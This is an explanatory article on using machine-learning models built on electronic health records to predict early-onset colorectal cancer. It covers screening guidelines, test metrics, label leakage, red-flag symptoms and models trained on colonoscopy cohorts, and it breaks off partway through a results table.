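# Predicting early-onset colorectal cancer from electronic health records, and the safety of using such models to change screening ages

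## What is early-onset colorectal cancer, and how is the age to start screening decided?

Colorectal cancer is cancer of the colon or rectum. Doctors call it early-onset when it appears before age 50. The American Cancer Society, a US charity that compiles cancer statistics and writes screening guidelines, expects 158,850 new cases and 55,230 deaths among people of all ages in the United States in 2026. More than half of the new patients will be 65 or older, but the disease is becoming less common among older Americans and more common among younger ones, most of whom are too young for routine screening.

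Researchers have trained machine-learning models to calculate a patient's risk score for early-onset colorectal cancer from electronic health records (EHRs), which hold diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and visits. Some researchers propose using these scores to decide who should start screening early. A model can rank patients very well in old records without improving anyone's health, because any improvement depends on who then gets tested and what happens as a result. Whether the proposal makes sense therefore depends partly on the disease and on why guideline writers chose the current starting age.

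### From polyp to cancer

Most colorectal cancers start as a polyp, a growth on the inner lining of the colon or rectum. Most polyps never turn into cancer, and those that do usually take years. *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test* (Gounder, 2026) gives a lead time of up to 10 to 15 years. On that timetable, a cancer found at 42 was already a polyp when the patient was about 30, though the figure describes colorectal cancer in general and may not hold for every tumour in a young adult. Colorectal neoplasia means cancers together with the polyps that can become cancer. Polyps are high-risk when their size, number or tissue type makes later cancer more likely.

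This cancer develops slowly, so screening can prevent it as well as catch it early. Doctors can remove a polyp that might have become cancer. In ACS NCCRT's *Inside the New American Cancer Society Colorectal Cancer Screening Guidelines* (2026), a presentation to a coalition of US screening organisations, the Society's head of screening, Robert Smith, attributed 80% of the long-term reduction in deaths to finding and removing precancerous growths.

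In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube through the rectum and colon and can cut out polyps during the same procedure. The patient has to empty the bowel beforehand, usually has sedation and needs someone to take them home. After a clear result, a person at average risk waits 10 years for the next colonoscopy. Serious harm is rare, but in *Screening for Colorectal Cancer* (2020), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that grades preventive care, lists heart and circulatory problems linked to sedation, damage to the colon, and bleeding.

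The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) is much easier for the patient than a colonoscopy. The patient collects a stool sample at home once a year, and a laboratory checks it for hidden blood. FIT cannot remove polyps, so a positive result only matters if a colonoscopy follows, preferably within six months according to the American Cancer Society (2026). Often none does. Smith presented figures from 38 US health care organisations, where the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within 180 days of an abnormal stool test ranged from 13.1% to 66.9%, with a median of 47.9%. A risk score detects neither blood nor polyps, so a person with a high score still needs a test, and perhaps a second test after that.

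### Screening is not diagnosis

Screening means looking for disease in people who have no symptoms, while diagnostic testing means looking for the cause of a symptom. A colonoscopy can be used for either, but the rules about age apply only to screening. A 30-year-old with rectal bleeding should see a doctor now, regardless of the screening age.

The American Cancer Society's *Colorectal Cancer Drops in Older Adults and Rises in Younger Ones* lists rectal bleeding, abdominal pain, diarrhoea and iron-deficiency anaemia as red flags. All four have more common and less dangerous causes, such as haemorrhoids, infection or irritable bowel syndrome, so they are easy to dismiss in a young adult. They are also common in young adults who have cancer. Rebecca Siegel, who leads the Society's surveillance research, told AJMC, a managed-care trade publication, that more than 40% of patients under 50 have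 symptoms such as rectal bleeding or blood in the stool.

The distinction matters for models that use health records because those records contain signs of symptoms, such as a low blood count, a visit for bleeding or a prescription for iron. If a model gives a 38-year-old a high score mainly because of unexplained anaemia, the alert may be valuable. But existing medical advice already calls for investigating the anaemia, so the alert is not a reason to change the age at which healthy people start screening.

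Nor does the standard starting age cover everyone without symptoms. It applies to people at "average risk", which in the Society's guideline excludes anyone with

- a personal history of colorectal cancer or of adenomatous polyps, the common precancerous type;
- a strong family history of the disease;
- a known or suspected hereditary syndrome, such as Lynch syndrome;
- inflammatory bowel disease;
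- past radiation treatment to the abdomen or pelvis.

People in these groups may need to start before 45 or be tested more often. Guidelines therefore already vary the starting age by risk, using a few strong, well-understood factors, whereas a model would use hundreds of weak ones.

### How common it is, and in whom

Siegel and the Society's other researchers expect 24,640 of the 2026 cases to fall in people under 50, according to Live Science's *Colorectal cancer is now the most common cause of cancer deaths* (2026). That is 15.5% of the total. The USPSTF's *Draft Recommendation Statement* (2020) had put the share at 10.5%. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* breaks down recent US cases and deaths by age:

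| Age | Share of new cases, 2019–2023 | Share of deaths, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20–34 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 35–44 | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| 45–54 | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 55–64 | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| 65–74 | 25.9% | 25.6% |
| 75–84 | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 85 and over | 9.6% | 18.7% |

People under 45 account for 7.7% of new cases, or roughly 12,000 of those expected in 2026. The Society's figures give the same number, since half of all diagnoses under 50 come at ages 45 to 49. Among the roughly 110 million Americans aged 20 to 44, 12,000 cancers a year is about 11 per 100,000, or one person in 9,000. The same number of cancers occurs at ages 45 to 49 in a group less than a fifth as large, so the yearly rate there is more than five times as high. Risk rises steeply through the forties, and much of the argument about starting ages is over how high it should be before screening begins.

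Between 2013 and 2022, colorectal cancer incidence rose by 3% a year at ages 20 to 49 and fell by 2.5% a year at ages 65 and over. The rise in younger adults may have sped up recently. *Temporal Trends in Six Major Cancers*, an analysis of more than 2.6 million colorectal cancers, found that early-onset disease increased by 5.6% a year in women and 5.4% a year in men from 2018 to 2023. Screening could explain part of that acceleration, because it expanded to people in their late forties during those years and would have led to some earlier diagnoses.

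But screening cannot explain the rise in deaths. Colorectal cancer mortality under 50 has risen by 1% a year since 2004, and the disease now kills more Americans under 50 than any other cancer. The American Cancer Society's estimates imply about 3,900 such deaths in 2026. In the Society's *Rectal Cancer Incidence Rising After Decades of Decline* (2026), Siegel takes the rising death rate as confirmation of "a real uptick in disease", the cause of which is not yet known.

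Whatever the cause, it seems to be tied to when people were born. In Smith's presentation, risk was lowest among people born around 1950; those born in the 1990s have about twice their risk of colon cancer and four times their risk of rectal cancer. The increase is concentrated at the lower end of the bowel. Since 1998, the rate in people under 50 has risen from 2.1 to 3.7 per 100,000 for the sigmoid colon, the section nearest the rectum, and from 3.6 to 6.6 for the rectum. Early-onset disease is rising in every racial and ethnic group in the Society's statistics, from 2% a year in Black Americans to 4% in Hispanic Americans. The groups differ far more in incidence than in how it is changing. Across all ages, incidence is 80.9 per 100,000 in Alaska Native people and 35.2 in White Americans.

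Younger patients also tend to be diagnosed late. By the time of diagnosis, the cancer has spread beyond where it began in three out of four patients under 50, and it has reached distant organs in 27%. Across all ages, five-year survival is 91.3% for cancers that have not spread and 16.9% for those that have spread to distant parts of the body. This difference is the usual argument for finding cancers sooner, but it slightly overstates the benefit because survival is measured from the date of diagnosis. Finding a cancer a year earlier adds a year of measured survival even if the patient's date of death does not change.

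### How the starting age came down from 50 to 45

Smith set out the conditions that a screening guideline must meet. The disease must be an important problem both in the population and in the age group where screening would begin. The tests must be accurate, treating hidden disease must reduce illness and death, and the benefits must outweigh the harms. The age-group condition decides the starting age. Younger people have fewer cancers and dangerous polyps to find, so screening them brings less benefit per person, but a colonoscopy still carries some risk and the burden of testing is no smaller.

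For decades, the recommended age to start screening in the United States was 50. The American Cancer Society lowered it to 45 in May 2018 because rates were rising in younger adults. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) proposed the same change in October 2020, noting that incidence at 45 had come close to the level seen at 50 and citing simulation studies in which the earlier start prevented more deaths. It made the change final in May 2021. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) gives screening at ages 50 to 75 an A, the panel's highest grade, and screening at 45 to 49 a B.

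The Society makes the same distinction by calling its recommendation to screen from 50 "strong" and its recommendation to start at 45 "qualified". It uses "qualified" when there is clear evidence of benefit but less certainty about the balance of benefits and harms, or about what patients would want. Neither body considers the case for screening in the late forties as settled as the case for screening in the fifties, and the case for starting at 38 or 42 is weaker still.

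In May 2026 the American Cancer Society updated its guideline for the first time in eight years, adding new stool and blood tests but leaving the starting age at 45. In *What You Need to Know About the Latest Colorectal Cancer Screening Recommendations*, the Society's chief scientific officer, William Dahut, said it had not lowered the age because rates at ages 40 to 44 are very low, less than half of those at 45 to 49. He did not say what rate would justify screening a younger group, but the comparison allows a rough estimate of how long his reasoning will hold. If incidence at 40 to 44 keeps growing by 3% a year, it will take at least 23 years to reach the present level at 45 to 49. At 5.5% a year, it would take about 13.

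The USPSTF's 2021 statement remains in force, and there is little sign of a successor. Each USPSTF review begins with a research plan, and the most recent one for this topic appears to be the USPSTF's *Final Research Plan* (2019), which led to the 2021 statement. The panel considered no recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026, a period of cancelled meetings, firings and staff losses described in AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026). The US health department (HHS) announced eight new members in *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (2026). When the panel met again on November 19, it considered draft recommendations on cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression. Canada's equivalent body is scoping an update to its colorectal guideline, according to the Canadian Task Force's *Status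 of Upcoming Guidelines*.

### Four numbers for judging a test

Four measures recur in research on screening tests and prediction models, and one invented example is enough to define them. Take 10,010 people, of whom 10 have cancer. A model flags 508 of them as high risk:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 500 | 508 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,500 | 9,502 |
| Total | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

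Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 8 out of 508, or 1.6%. So even with 95% specificity, the odds are more than 60 to 1 that a flagged person does not have cancer.

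Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as high. A lower cutoff catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank people with cancer above people without it, regardless of the cutoff. Pairing each of the 10 people with cancer with each of the 10,000 without makes 100,000 pairs. If the person with cancer has the higher score in 90,000 of them, the AUC is 0.90. A tie counts as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

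If the disease were ten times as common, with 100 cancers alongside the same 10,000 healthy people, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUC would not change. It would flag 80 people with cancer and the same 500 without it, so the PPV would rise from 1.6% to 13.8%. Of these four measures, only the PPV depends on how common the disease is, and it is the one a flagged patient most needs to know.

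A test's sensitivity also depends on whether it is measured for cancer or for the advanced precancerous growths whose removal prevents cancer. According to Smith's presentation, the newest stool DNA test detects 93.9% of colorectal cancers but 43.4% of advanced precancerous growths, and Shield, a blood test, detects 83.1% of the cancers and 13.2% of the growths.

### The cancers below the line

Screening from age 45 could reach half of all early-onset cancers, but only 37% of Americans aged 45 to 49 are up to date with it. Greater uptake of existing tests could therefore considerably reduce the harm from early-onset disease without a predictive model.

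The other half, about 12,000 cancers a year, occurs in people below the starting age. Screening all of them would mean testing 110 million adults, of whom one in 9,000 develops the disease in a given year, and no guideline body recommends this. But risk must vary widely around that low average. Based on Dahut's comparison, a 42-year-old would need a little over twice the average risk for their age to match a typical person in their late forties, whom both US bodies would screen. An adult under 45 would need more than five times the average risk for that whole age group. Doctors can already identify some of these people by family history or hereditary syndromes. The case for prediction models depends on there being many more who have no such history, but whose ordinary medical records distinguish them clearly enough for a doctor to act before symptoms appear.

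## How does a model turn a health record into a forecast of cancer?

A health record is a list of dated entries that doctors, laboratories and billing staff made for their own purposes. A prediction model needs standardised input, usually a row of numbers for each patient, and researchers have to make several choices when converting the record into that form. The example below applies the procedure from *Predicting Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer in Individuals Below Screening Age Using Machine Learning* (Sun, Mobley and colleagues, 2025) to a fictional patient. The study built models for people under 45 from the records of OneFlorida+, a research network of health systems in the south-eastern United States.

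### One record, step by step

A 41-year-old woman learns on 2 June 2025 that she has colon cancer. Researchers later include her among the cases from which a model will learn. Her record before that date contains these entries:

| Date | Entry | Grouped as | Longest prediction window that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Heartburn; omeprazole | Reflux disease; proton pump inhibitors | 3 years |
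| May 2022 | Second-degree haemorrhoids | Haemorrhoids | 3 years |
| February 2024 | Tiredness | Malaise and fatigue | 1 year |
| January 2025 | Iron-deficiency anaemia; iron tablets | Iron-deficiency anaemias; oral iron | None |
| April 2025 | Abdominal pain; CT scan | Abdominal pain; CT scan of the abdomen | None |
| May 2025 | Laxative to empty the bowel | Osmotic laxatives | None |

Researchers begin by grouping the codes. The International Classification of Diseases has a separate code for each of four degrees of haemorrhoids, and too few patients have any one of them for a model to learn much from it. Sun and colleagues merged diagnosis codes into Phecodes, which are broader disease categories designed for research. They also merged drug products into drug classes, and billing codes for procedures into procedure types. Each group becomes a column in a large table. In the simplest version,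 a patient has a 1 in the column if the condition appears in the record and a 0 if it does not. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) built such a table with about 27,000 columns for patients of all ages. Grouping makes patterns easier to find, but it discards detail. The woman's haemorrhoids become a single 1, regardless of how severe they were or whether they bled.

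A 0 is ambiguous, because the patient may not have had the condition or may never have mentioned it to a doctor. Missing measurements are more obvious. Sun and colleagues had no body mass index for 35% of their colon cancer cases and 50% of the matched controls, and they filled missing values with the sample average. If nobody recorded the woman's blood pressure, the model receives an average that looks like a real reading. Cases also had more measurements than controls, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, so the pattern of missing data can separate the two groups without measuring anything about the bowel.

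The researchers then decide how much of the record to give the model. The woman's index date is 2 June 2025, the date of her diagnosis. For each control, Sun and colleagues used the visit closest to the matched case's diagnosis. The prediction window is the period just before the index date, and the model gets no data from it. The observation window is the period before that, and the model gets its data from there. With a one-year prediction window, the model gets the entries for the woman's heartburn, haemorrhoids and tiredness but not her anaemia. With a five-year window, it gets none of the entries in the table.

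Finally, an algorithm looks for patterns that separate cases from controls in most of the patients, and the researchers test the finished model on the rest. Given the woman's row of numbers, the model produces a score between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues matched five controls to each case, so one in six people in their data had colorectal cancer, whereas about one American in 9,000 aged 20 to 44 develops it in a year. The score would therefore be far too high as an estimate of her chance of having cancer unless researchers recalibrated it, meaning adjusted it to match how often the disease occurs in the population.

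### Five kinds of model

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common methods. It gives each column a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the patient and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an entry in the patient's row and each b is its weight. A weight of 0.69 doubles the odds of being a case, since e^0.69 is about 2. Logistic regression applies the same weight whatever else the record contains, so tiredness multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the patient also has haemorrhoids, unless researchers add a column for the combination.

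Some models use decision trees, which sort patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have anaemia and then whether they are over 40. A random forest averages the answers of hundreds of trees, each built from a random sample of the patients and columns, so the quirks of any one tree have little effect on the forecast. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Most of the research on this subject uses XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting.

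A neural network passes the numbers through several layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's output and applies a simple non-linear function to it. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known outcomes. Neural networks can represent very complicated patterns, but they usually need many examples, and few cases of early-onset cancer are available.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind AI chatbots, offer a way around that shortage. A transformer processes a health record as a sequence of events, much as a chatbot processes a sentence as a sequence of words, and calculates how relevant each event is to the others. Researchers first pretrain it on the records of a very large number of patients, most of whom never had the cancer in question, for example by having it predict the next event. They then adapt it to predict the cancer, using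 a much smaller number of cases.

Park and colleagues compared two pretrained models with XGBoost at predicting colorectal cancer three years before diagnosis in adults of all ages. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.806. CEHR-GPT, which learns to predict the next event, reached 0.827, and MOTOR, which learns to predict the time until various events, reached 0.878. MOTOR was also given laboratory results and other observations that XGBoost was not, so its lead may not come entirely from pretraining. However, adding such data to CEHR-GPT made little difference.

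### What SHAP values explain

When a model uses thousands of columns or hundreds of trees, nobody can see at a glance why a patient's score is high. The most popular way to explain a score is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides it among the entries that produced it. SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings according to what each player contributed.

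Suppose a model uses only haemorrhoids and tiredness, and its average score is 0.17. Haemorrhoids alone would raise the score to 0.23 and tiredness alone to 0.19, but a patient with both scores 0.33. Haemorrhoids therefore add 0.06 if counted first and 0.14 if counted second, and their SHAP value is the average of the two, 0.10. Tiredness adds 0.02 if counted first and 0.10 if counted second, so its SHAP value is 0.06. The two SHAP values add up to 0.16, the difference between this patient's score and the average. With more columns, each SHAP value is an average over every possible order.

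This calculation explains the model's output but contains no information about biology, so a column can have a high SHAP value even if what it records doesn't cause cancer. CT scans contributed substantially to the predictions of Sun and colleagues' models, but the researchers thought radiation from the scans was unlikely to have caused the cancers. Some patients may have been scanned because of symptoms from an undiagnosed tumour, and others may have had better access to care.

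Body weight is easier to misinterpret. Being underweight raised the scores for both colon and rectal cancer, and being overweight lowered the score for rectal cancer. Undiagnosed cancer can cause weight loss, so these SHAP values don't show that gaining weight is protective. *Metabolic and Laboratory Biomarkers in Early-Onset Versus Late-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, a matched case-control study from 2026, linked early-onset disease to obesity. It cautions that blood abnormalities in the two years before diagnosis may also be effects of a hidden cancer.

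SHAP is more useful for finding faults in a model. Park and colleagues applied it to their breast cancer model and found "acquired absence of breast" among the top features, even three years before the recorded diagnosis. Women who have had a breast removed have often already had breast cancer, so the recorded date of first diagnosis was probably wrong for some patients. If so, the three-year gap did not keep the diagnosis out of the data. Park and colleagues consider this kind of check nearly infeasible for large pretrained models.

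### The surge before diagnosis

The fictional patient was diagnosed in June 2025, but her doctors were already investigating by April at the latest. Her record up to the day of diagnosis therefore includes a CT scan and a laxative for bowel preparation. A model that uses all of this record can give her a high score because these entries show that an investigation is under way. This is label leakage, the use of information that exists only because somebody already suspects or has made the diagnosis.

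*A steep increase in healthcare seeking behaviour in the last months* (Kuiper, van Herk-Sukel and colleagues, 2021) showed how strong the effect can be. It compared 6,087 Dutch patients with 24,348 controls of the same sex and birth year. In the six months before the official date of diagnosis, between 35% and 45% of patients, depending on the site of the tumour, already had a family doctor's entry for colorectal cancer, while almost no controls did. This may be because the dates in the two sets of records differed slightly, or because some doctors entered the diagnosis before a specialist confirmed it.

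Removing the cancer codes would not solve the problem. Across the three tumour sites, about 44% of patients received a new prescription for an osmotic laxative in those six months, most likely to prepare for a colonoscopy, compared with 2% of controls. For a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of patients and controls who have it. A model using only this prescription would therefore have an AUC of about 0.71 but would be useless for forecasting cancer.

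Other signals are less obvious and begin earlier. Kuiper and colleagues found that patients began to visit family doctors more often than controls eight months before a diagnosis of cancer in the upper colon, five months before one in the lower colon, and four months before one of rectal cancer. Moullet, Funston and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-diagnostic clinical features and blood tests in patients with colorectal cancer*, estimated when symptoms and abnormal blood tests became more frequent in the records of 7,549 English patients. Visits for rectal bleeding began to rise 10 months before a diagnosis of colon cancer and eight months before one of rectal cancer. Low haemoglobin, the usual laboratory sign of anaemia, became more common nine months before diagnosis of either cancer. In another English study, *Do colorectal cancer patients diagnosed as an emergency differ from non-emergency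 patients*, consultations for relevant symptoms stayed low and stable until 12 to 17 months before diagnosis and rose most in the last six months.

Those patients were mostly older. The average age in the Dutch study was 69, and only about a fifth of Moullet and colleagues' patients were under 60. The best evidence on younger adults comes from British Columbia. *Patterns of Healthcare Utilization Leading to Diagnosis of Young-Onset Colorectal Cancer (yCRC)* (Farooq, Brown and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,567 patients there who were under 50. Their median number of outpatient visits rose from three in the fifth year before diagnosis to eight in the last, with the steepest increase in the final two months. After adjustment for other differences, they had 11% more visits than controls in the last year but 19% fewer in the year before that. The study's design may partly explain the shortfall, because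 the researchers chose only controls who had used health care around the time of the matched patient's diagnosis. Still, the researchers found no sign that young patients visited doctors unusually often for years before diagnosis.

Researchers usually respond to leakage by deleting suspicious codes, lengthening the prediction window, or both. Sun and colleagues removed entries connected with colorectal cancer and, in a stricter version, with any cancer, after which anaemia became one of the most important predictors. Longer windows also reduce accuracy. Even in the less strict version, the best AUC for colon cancer fell from 0.811 with no gap to 0.686 with a gap of five years. Part of that drop comes from losing real early signs and part from removing leakage, but the two can't be separated using the AUC alone.

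Clinics also cannot reproduce a prediction window exactly. Researchers set the window by counting back from a known diagnosis date. A doctor running the model on a current patient has no such date, so the model uses everything in the record up to that day, including any investigation already under way.

### Red-flag symptoms in younger patients

Uninvestigated bleeding is early evidence of the disease rather than leakage, because it exists whether or not a doctor suspects cancer. *Red-flag signs and symptoms for earlier diagnosis of early-onset colorectal cancer* (Fritz, Otegbeye and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 5,075 Americans under 50 who had the disease with those of matched controls. It tested 17 signs and symptoms recorded between three months and two years before the index date. The four that stood out were the American Cancer Society's red flags: rectal bleeding,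 abdominal pain, diarrhoea and iron-deficiency anaemia. Having one of the four was associated with 1.9 times the risk, two with 3.6 times and three or more with 6.5 times. Yin Cao, the study's senior investigator, singled out bleeding and iron-deficiency anaemia as reasons for timely endoscopy in Washington University School of Medicine's *Red flags indicate risk for early-onset colorectal cancer*.

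The number of red flags began to predict cancer 18 months before diagnosis, so a 12-month prediction window does not remove every effect of symptoms. But few patients had a red flag that early. About 19% had their first between three months and two years before diagnosis, and half of those waited more than 8.7 months to be diagnosed. Another 49% had their first within the last three months, typically about two weeks before diagnosis. Nearly a third appear to have had no red flag in their claims.

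Demb, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Red Flag Signs and Symptoms for Patients With Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, pooled results from 81 studies around the world. Among patients with early-onset colorectal cancer, 45% had blood in the stool, 40% had abdominal pain and 27% had a change in bowel habits. The median time from first symptom to diagnosis was about four months. Only five of the studies measured how strongly symptoms were associated with cancer, and their estimates for blood in the stool ranged from 5 to 54 times the usual likelihood. These estimates varied too much to combine, and the researchers could not calculate a positive predictive value, so the review gives no estimate of how likely cancer is in a young adult with bleeding.

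Insurance claims and diagnosis codes also miss many symptoms that doctors mention only in their notes. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, September 2026) uses a language model to find six of these symptoms (abdominal pain, rectal bleeding, rectal pain, diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss) and any family history of colorectal cancer. One component reads the note and proposes a yes or no for each finding, with a supporting quotation. A second puts the answers into a standard form, and a third checks that the quotation is in the note and supports the finding. If the check fails, a fourth proposes a correction. The check and correction can repeat up to five times before the system refers the question to a person, which happened for 1.5% of findings.

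The researchers tested VERGE on 578 notes that a clinician had labelled by hand, from patients aged 18 to 49 in a Dallas health system that serves many uninsured people. When VERGE reported a finding, it was right 85% of the time, up from 76% without the checking steps, but it detected only 70% of the findings the clinician had marked. Its most common error was to attach a real quotation to the wrong symptom, such as citing bleeding as proof of abdominal pain. It performed worst on family history, where it found about 3 of 18 cases. All the patients came from a group with at least one recorded symptom, and a larger share of VERGE's positive findings would probably be wrong in notes where symptoms are rarer. VERGE does not predict cancer, but it could give a prediction model better information about the symptoms that patients have told a doctor about.

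### What remains when the last year is removed

To test how much of a model's success depends on symptoms and investigations, researchers can hide them and see how well the older record predicts cancer. Raviez, Wang and Delaney did this in *How Deep is the Signal?* (November 2026), using family doctors' records from North West London. They pretrained a small transformer on 1.4 billion events from 3.6 million patients, then trained it further to recognise colorectal cancer using 13,490 cases and 37,321 controls. For all cases and controls, they removed the last 12 months of records before the index date.

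The test group consisted of 1,008 cases and 9,582 controls, matched on sex, year of birth and length of registration. All had been on a family doctor's register for at least 30 years, which let the researchers vary the amount of history without changing the patients. They scored each person 15 times, giving the model between two and 30 years of records before the 12-month gap:

| Years of history | AUC, transformer | AUC, XGBoost |
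|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.572 |
| 14 | 0.581 | 0.589 |
| 18 | 0.590 | 0.586 |
| 30 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

With two years of history, the transformer did only slightly better than guessing. With 18 years, its AUC was 0.040 higher (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.061), a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Records older than that brought no further improvement. Raviez and colleagues note that 18 years is compatible with the slow growth of polyps into cancer, which takes roughly 10 to 26 years in models of the disease. The plateau could also occur because older records are sparser and less detailed.

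The comparison may exaggerate the value of a long history. The researchers trained the model on full records and then tested it on shortened ones. A model trained on two-year histories might use them better.

Gradient boosting (XGBoost) did no worse than the transformer once it had about 12 years of history, even though it received only a count of how often each code appeared, not the order of events. The transformer did slightly better with the shortest histories. Its developers had changed the standard settings of a common technique for encoding the time between events, because a simulation showed that those settings would make events 25 to 35 years apart look more alike than events 20 years apart. They suspect that the transformer is too small and that a larger one might do better. But the similar results from two such different methods suggest that the data are the main limit on performance.

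Much of the gap between the AUC of 0.59 and the figures above 0.8 from Park and colleagues comes from matching. Because risk rises steeply with age, a random case in an unmatched comparison is usually older than a random control, so a model can rank most pairs correctly from age alone. Even if age is not an input, a model may be able to infer it from diagnoses such as cataracts and osteoarthritis. Raviez and colleagues matched each case to controls of the same sex born within two years, which prevented the model from using age or sex to tell them apart.

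Because of the matching, these figures can't fairly be compared with those of models meant for the whole population. But a matched comparison is close to what is needed for deciding whose screening age to change. A guideline can already use age, so the model has to identify which 41-year-olds are at higher risk than other 41-year-olds. The older record provided very little information for this kind of comparison.

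The result is inconclusive for young adults, however, because the test group was mostly older. Someone diagnosed at 41 could be included only if they had been on the register continuously since age 11. The group also came from one region and was unusually settled and probably less deprived than average. The researchers completed only one training run. Early-onset cancer may leave stronger traces in the record, or weaker ones because young adults have shorter medical histories.

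### Two uses for a score

A model could prompt doctors to investigate symptoms sooner, or it could forecast cancer in people who have none. For the first purpose, recent bleeding, anaemia and weight loss are the most useful information, so the last year of records should be kept. The benefit of an alert depends on what doctors would have done without it. *Closing the Diagnostic Gap in Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, repeats the standard advice to evaluate red flags promptly, so an alert helps if the patient's doctor has overlooked one. In Fritz and colleagues' data, the people with most to gain are the 19% whose first sign came more than three months before diagnosis. An alert would have saved very little time for those diagnosed two weeks after their first recorded sign.

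Changing a person's screening age depends on the second use, which requires a model that works on records from before the surge, in people without red flags. Preferably, the model would also find high-risk polyps while a doctor can still remove them. A prediction window helps but is not enough, since some patients have symptoms for more than a year before diagnosis. Researchers would also need to report results separately for people with no recorded red flags, because good performance in patients with red flags could hide a failure to forecast cancer in those without them.

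For the fictional patient, an alert in January 2025 could have pointed to her iron-deficiency anaemia and perhaps brought the diagnosis forward by several months. A forecast in early 2024 would have had to rely on heartburn, haemorrhoids and tiredness, which many 41-year-olds have without developing cancer.

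## How well do models built on colonoscopy patients predict?

A model needs examples of young adults with and without high-risk polyps to learn who has them. Ordinary health records are a poor source of these examples because most polyps cause no symptoms and go undetected unless someone looks for them. Some researchers therefore use only the records of people who have had a colonoscopy. They train a model to use other patient information, such as age, weight, blood tests and smoking, to predict what the doctor found.

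### Reliable outcomes, unusual patients

The advantage of this design is that researchers know, for almost every patient, whether polyps or cancer were present. In a dataset of ordinary patients, a person with no recorded diagnosis counts as healthy, even if they have a large polyp. In a colonoscopy cohort, a doctor has examined each patient's colon, and a pathologist has examined any tissue removed. Colonoscopy misses some polyps, especially small ones, but it rules out disease far more reliably than the absence of a billing code does.

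These models predict what is in the bowel on the day of the colonoscopy, not what will develop later. *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a review from September 2026, calls the two outcomes "not interchangeable". A 38-year-old with a clear colonoscopy counts as healthy in the training data even if they develop cancer at 48.

The main weakness of these models is that they are trained only on people who had a reason to have a colonoscopy. Below the screening age, that reason is usually a symptom or a family history, so these patients are unlike most of the people a screening programme would use the model on.

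Referral can even make a symptom look protective. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 people aged 40 have loose stools, and 3% of people have a high-risk polyp both in this group and among the other 9,000. Doctors send all 1,000 for a colonoscopy, but only 300 of the other 9,000, all with rectal bleeding. Of those 300, 10% have a high-risk polyp. In the colonoscopy records, the rate is then 3% among people with loose stools and 10% among everyone else. A model trained on these records would treat loose stools as a sign of lower risk, although people with and without them are equally likely to have a high-risk polyp.

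Real data can show the same pattern. In *Prevalence and risk of colorectal polyps among the Korean population*, patients under 50 who had a colonoscopy for a change in bowel habits had about a third of the odds of neoplasia of those who had one for screening (odds ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.97). The estimate is imprecise, and the screening patients may have been older, which could explain the difference. Still, 27% of the early-onset cancer patients in Demb and colleagues' review had a change in bowel habits, so a model that lowered the risk score for this symptom could give falsely reassuring scores to some of the people who most need a test.

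### An early attempt at Ohio State

Hussan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Utility of machine learning in developing a predictive model*, applied this design to adults aged 35 to 50. They believed theirs was the first study to use modern machine learning to predict colorectal neoplasia in this age group. From 5,588 people who had a colonoscopy at Ohio State University between November 2017 and February 2020, they kept 3,116 at average risk, excluding anyone with inflammatory bowel disease, previous polyps or colorectal cancer, a hereditary syndrome or a substantial family history. All 3,116 had a complete examination and a bowel clean enough to show polyps larger than 5 mm.

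The colonoscopy was for screening in 53% of participants and diagnostic in the other 47%. A fifth of all participants had gastrointestinal bleeding and 11% had abdominal pain. The average age was 46.5. About 1,650 people had a screening colonoscopy, and at most 407 of them were aged 46 to 49. Doctors generally refer people under 45 only for symptoms, so the other 1,200 or more were probably exactly 45 or 50. Most of them were probably 50, the usual age to start screening at the time. A large part of the training data therefore probably came from people who were old enough to be screened without a model.

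The predictors included age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol and tobacco use, cholesterol, haemoglobin, some medicines, average income in the patient's postcode, and the reason for the colonoscopy. Cholesterol results were missing for about 30% of participants and haemoglobin for 40%, so the researchers estimated the missing values from the other predictors.

They trained the models on 70% of the participants and tested them on the remaining 30%. The reference model was an ordinary logistic regression. Against it they set a random forest, a neural network, gradient boosting and regularised discriminant analysis, which works out what typical members of each group look like and assigns a patient to the group they resemble more. "Regularised" means that the method holds back extreme estimates, which small samples tend to produce. The main results were:

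| Outcome | Model | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Logistic regression | 0.43 (0.18–0.67) |
| Cancer | Neural network | 0.75 (0.48–1.00) |
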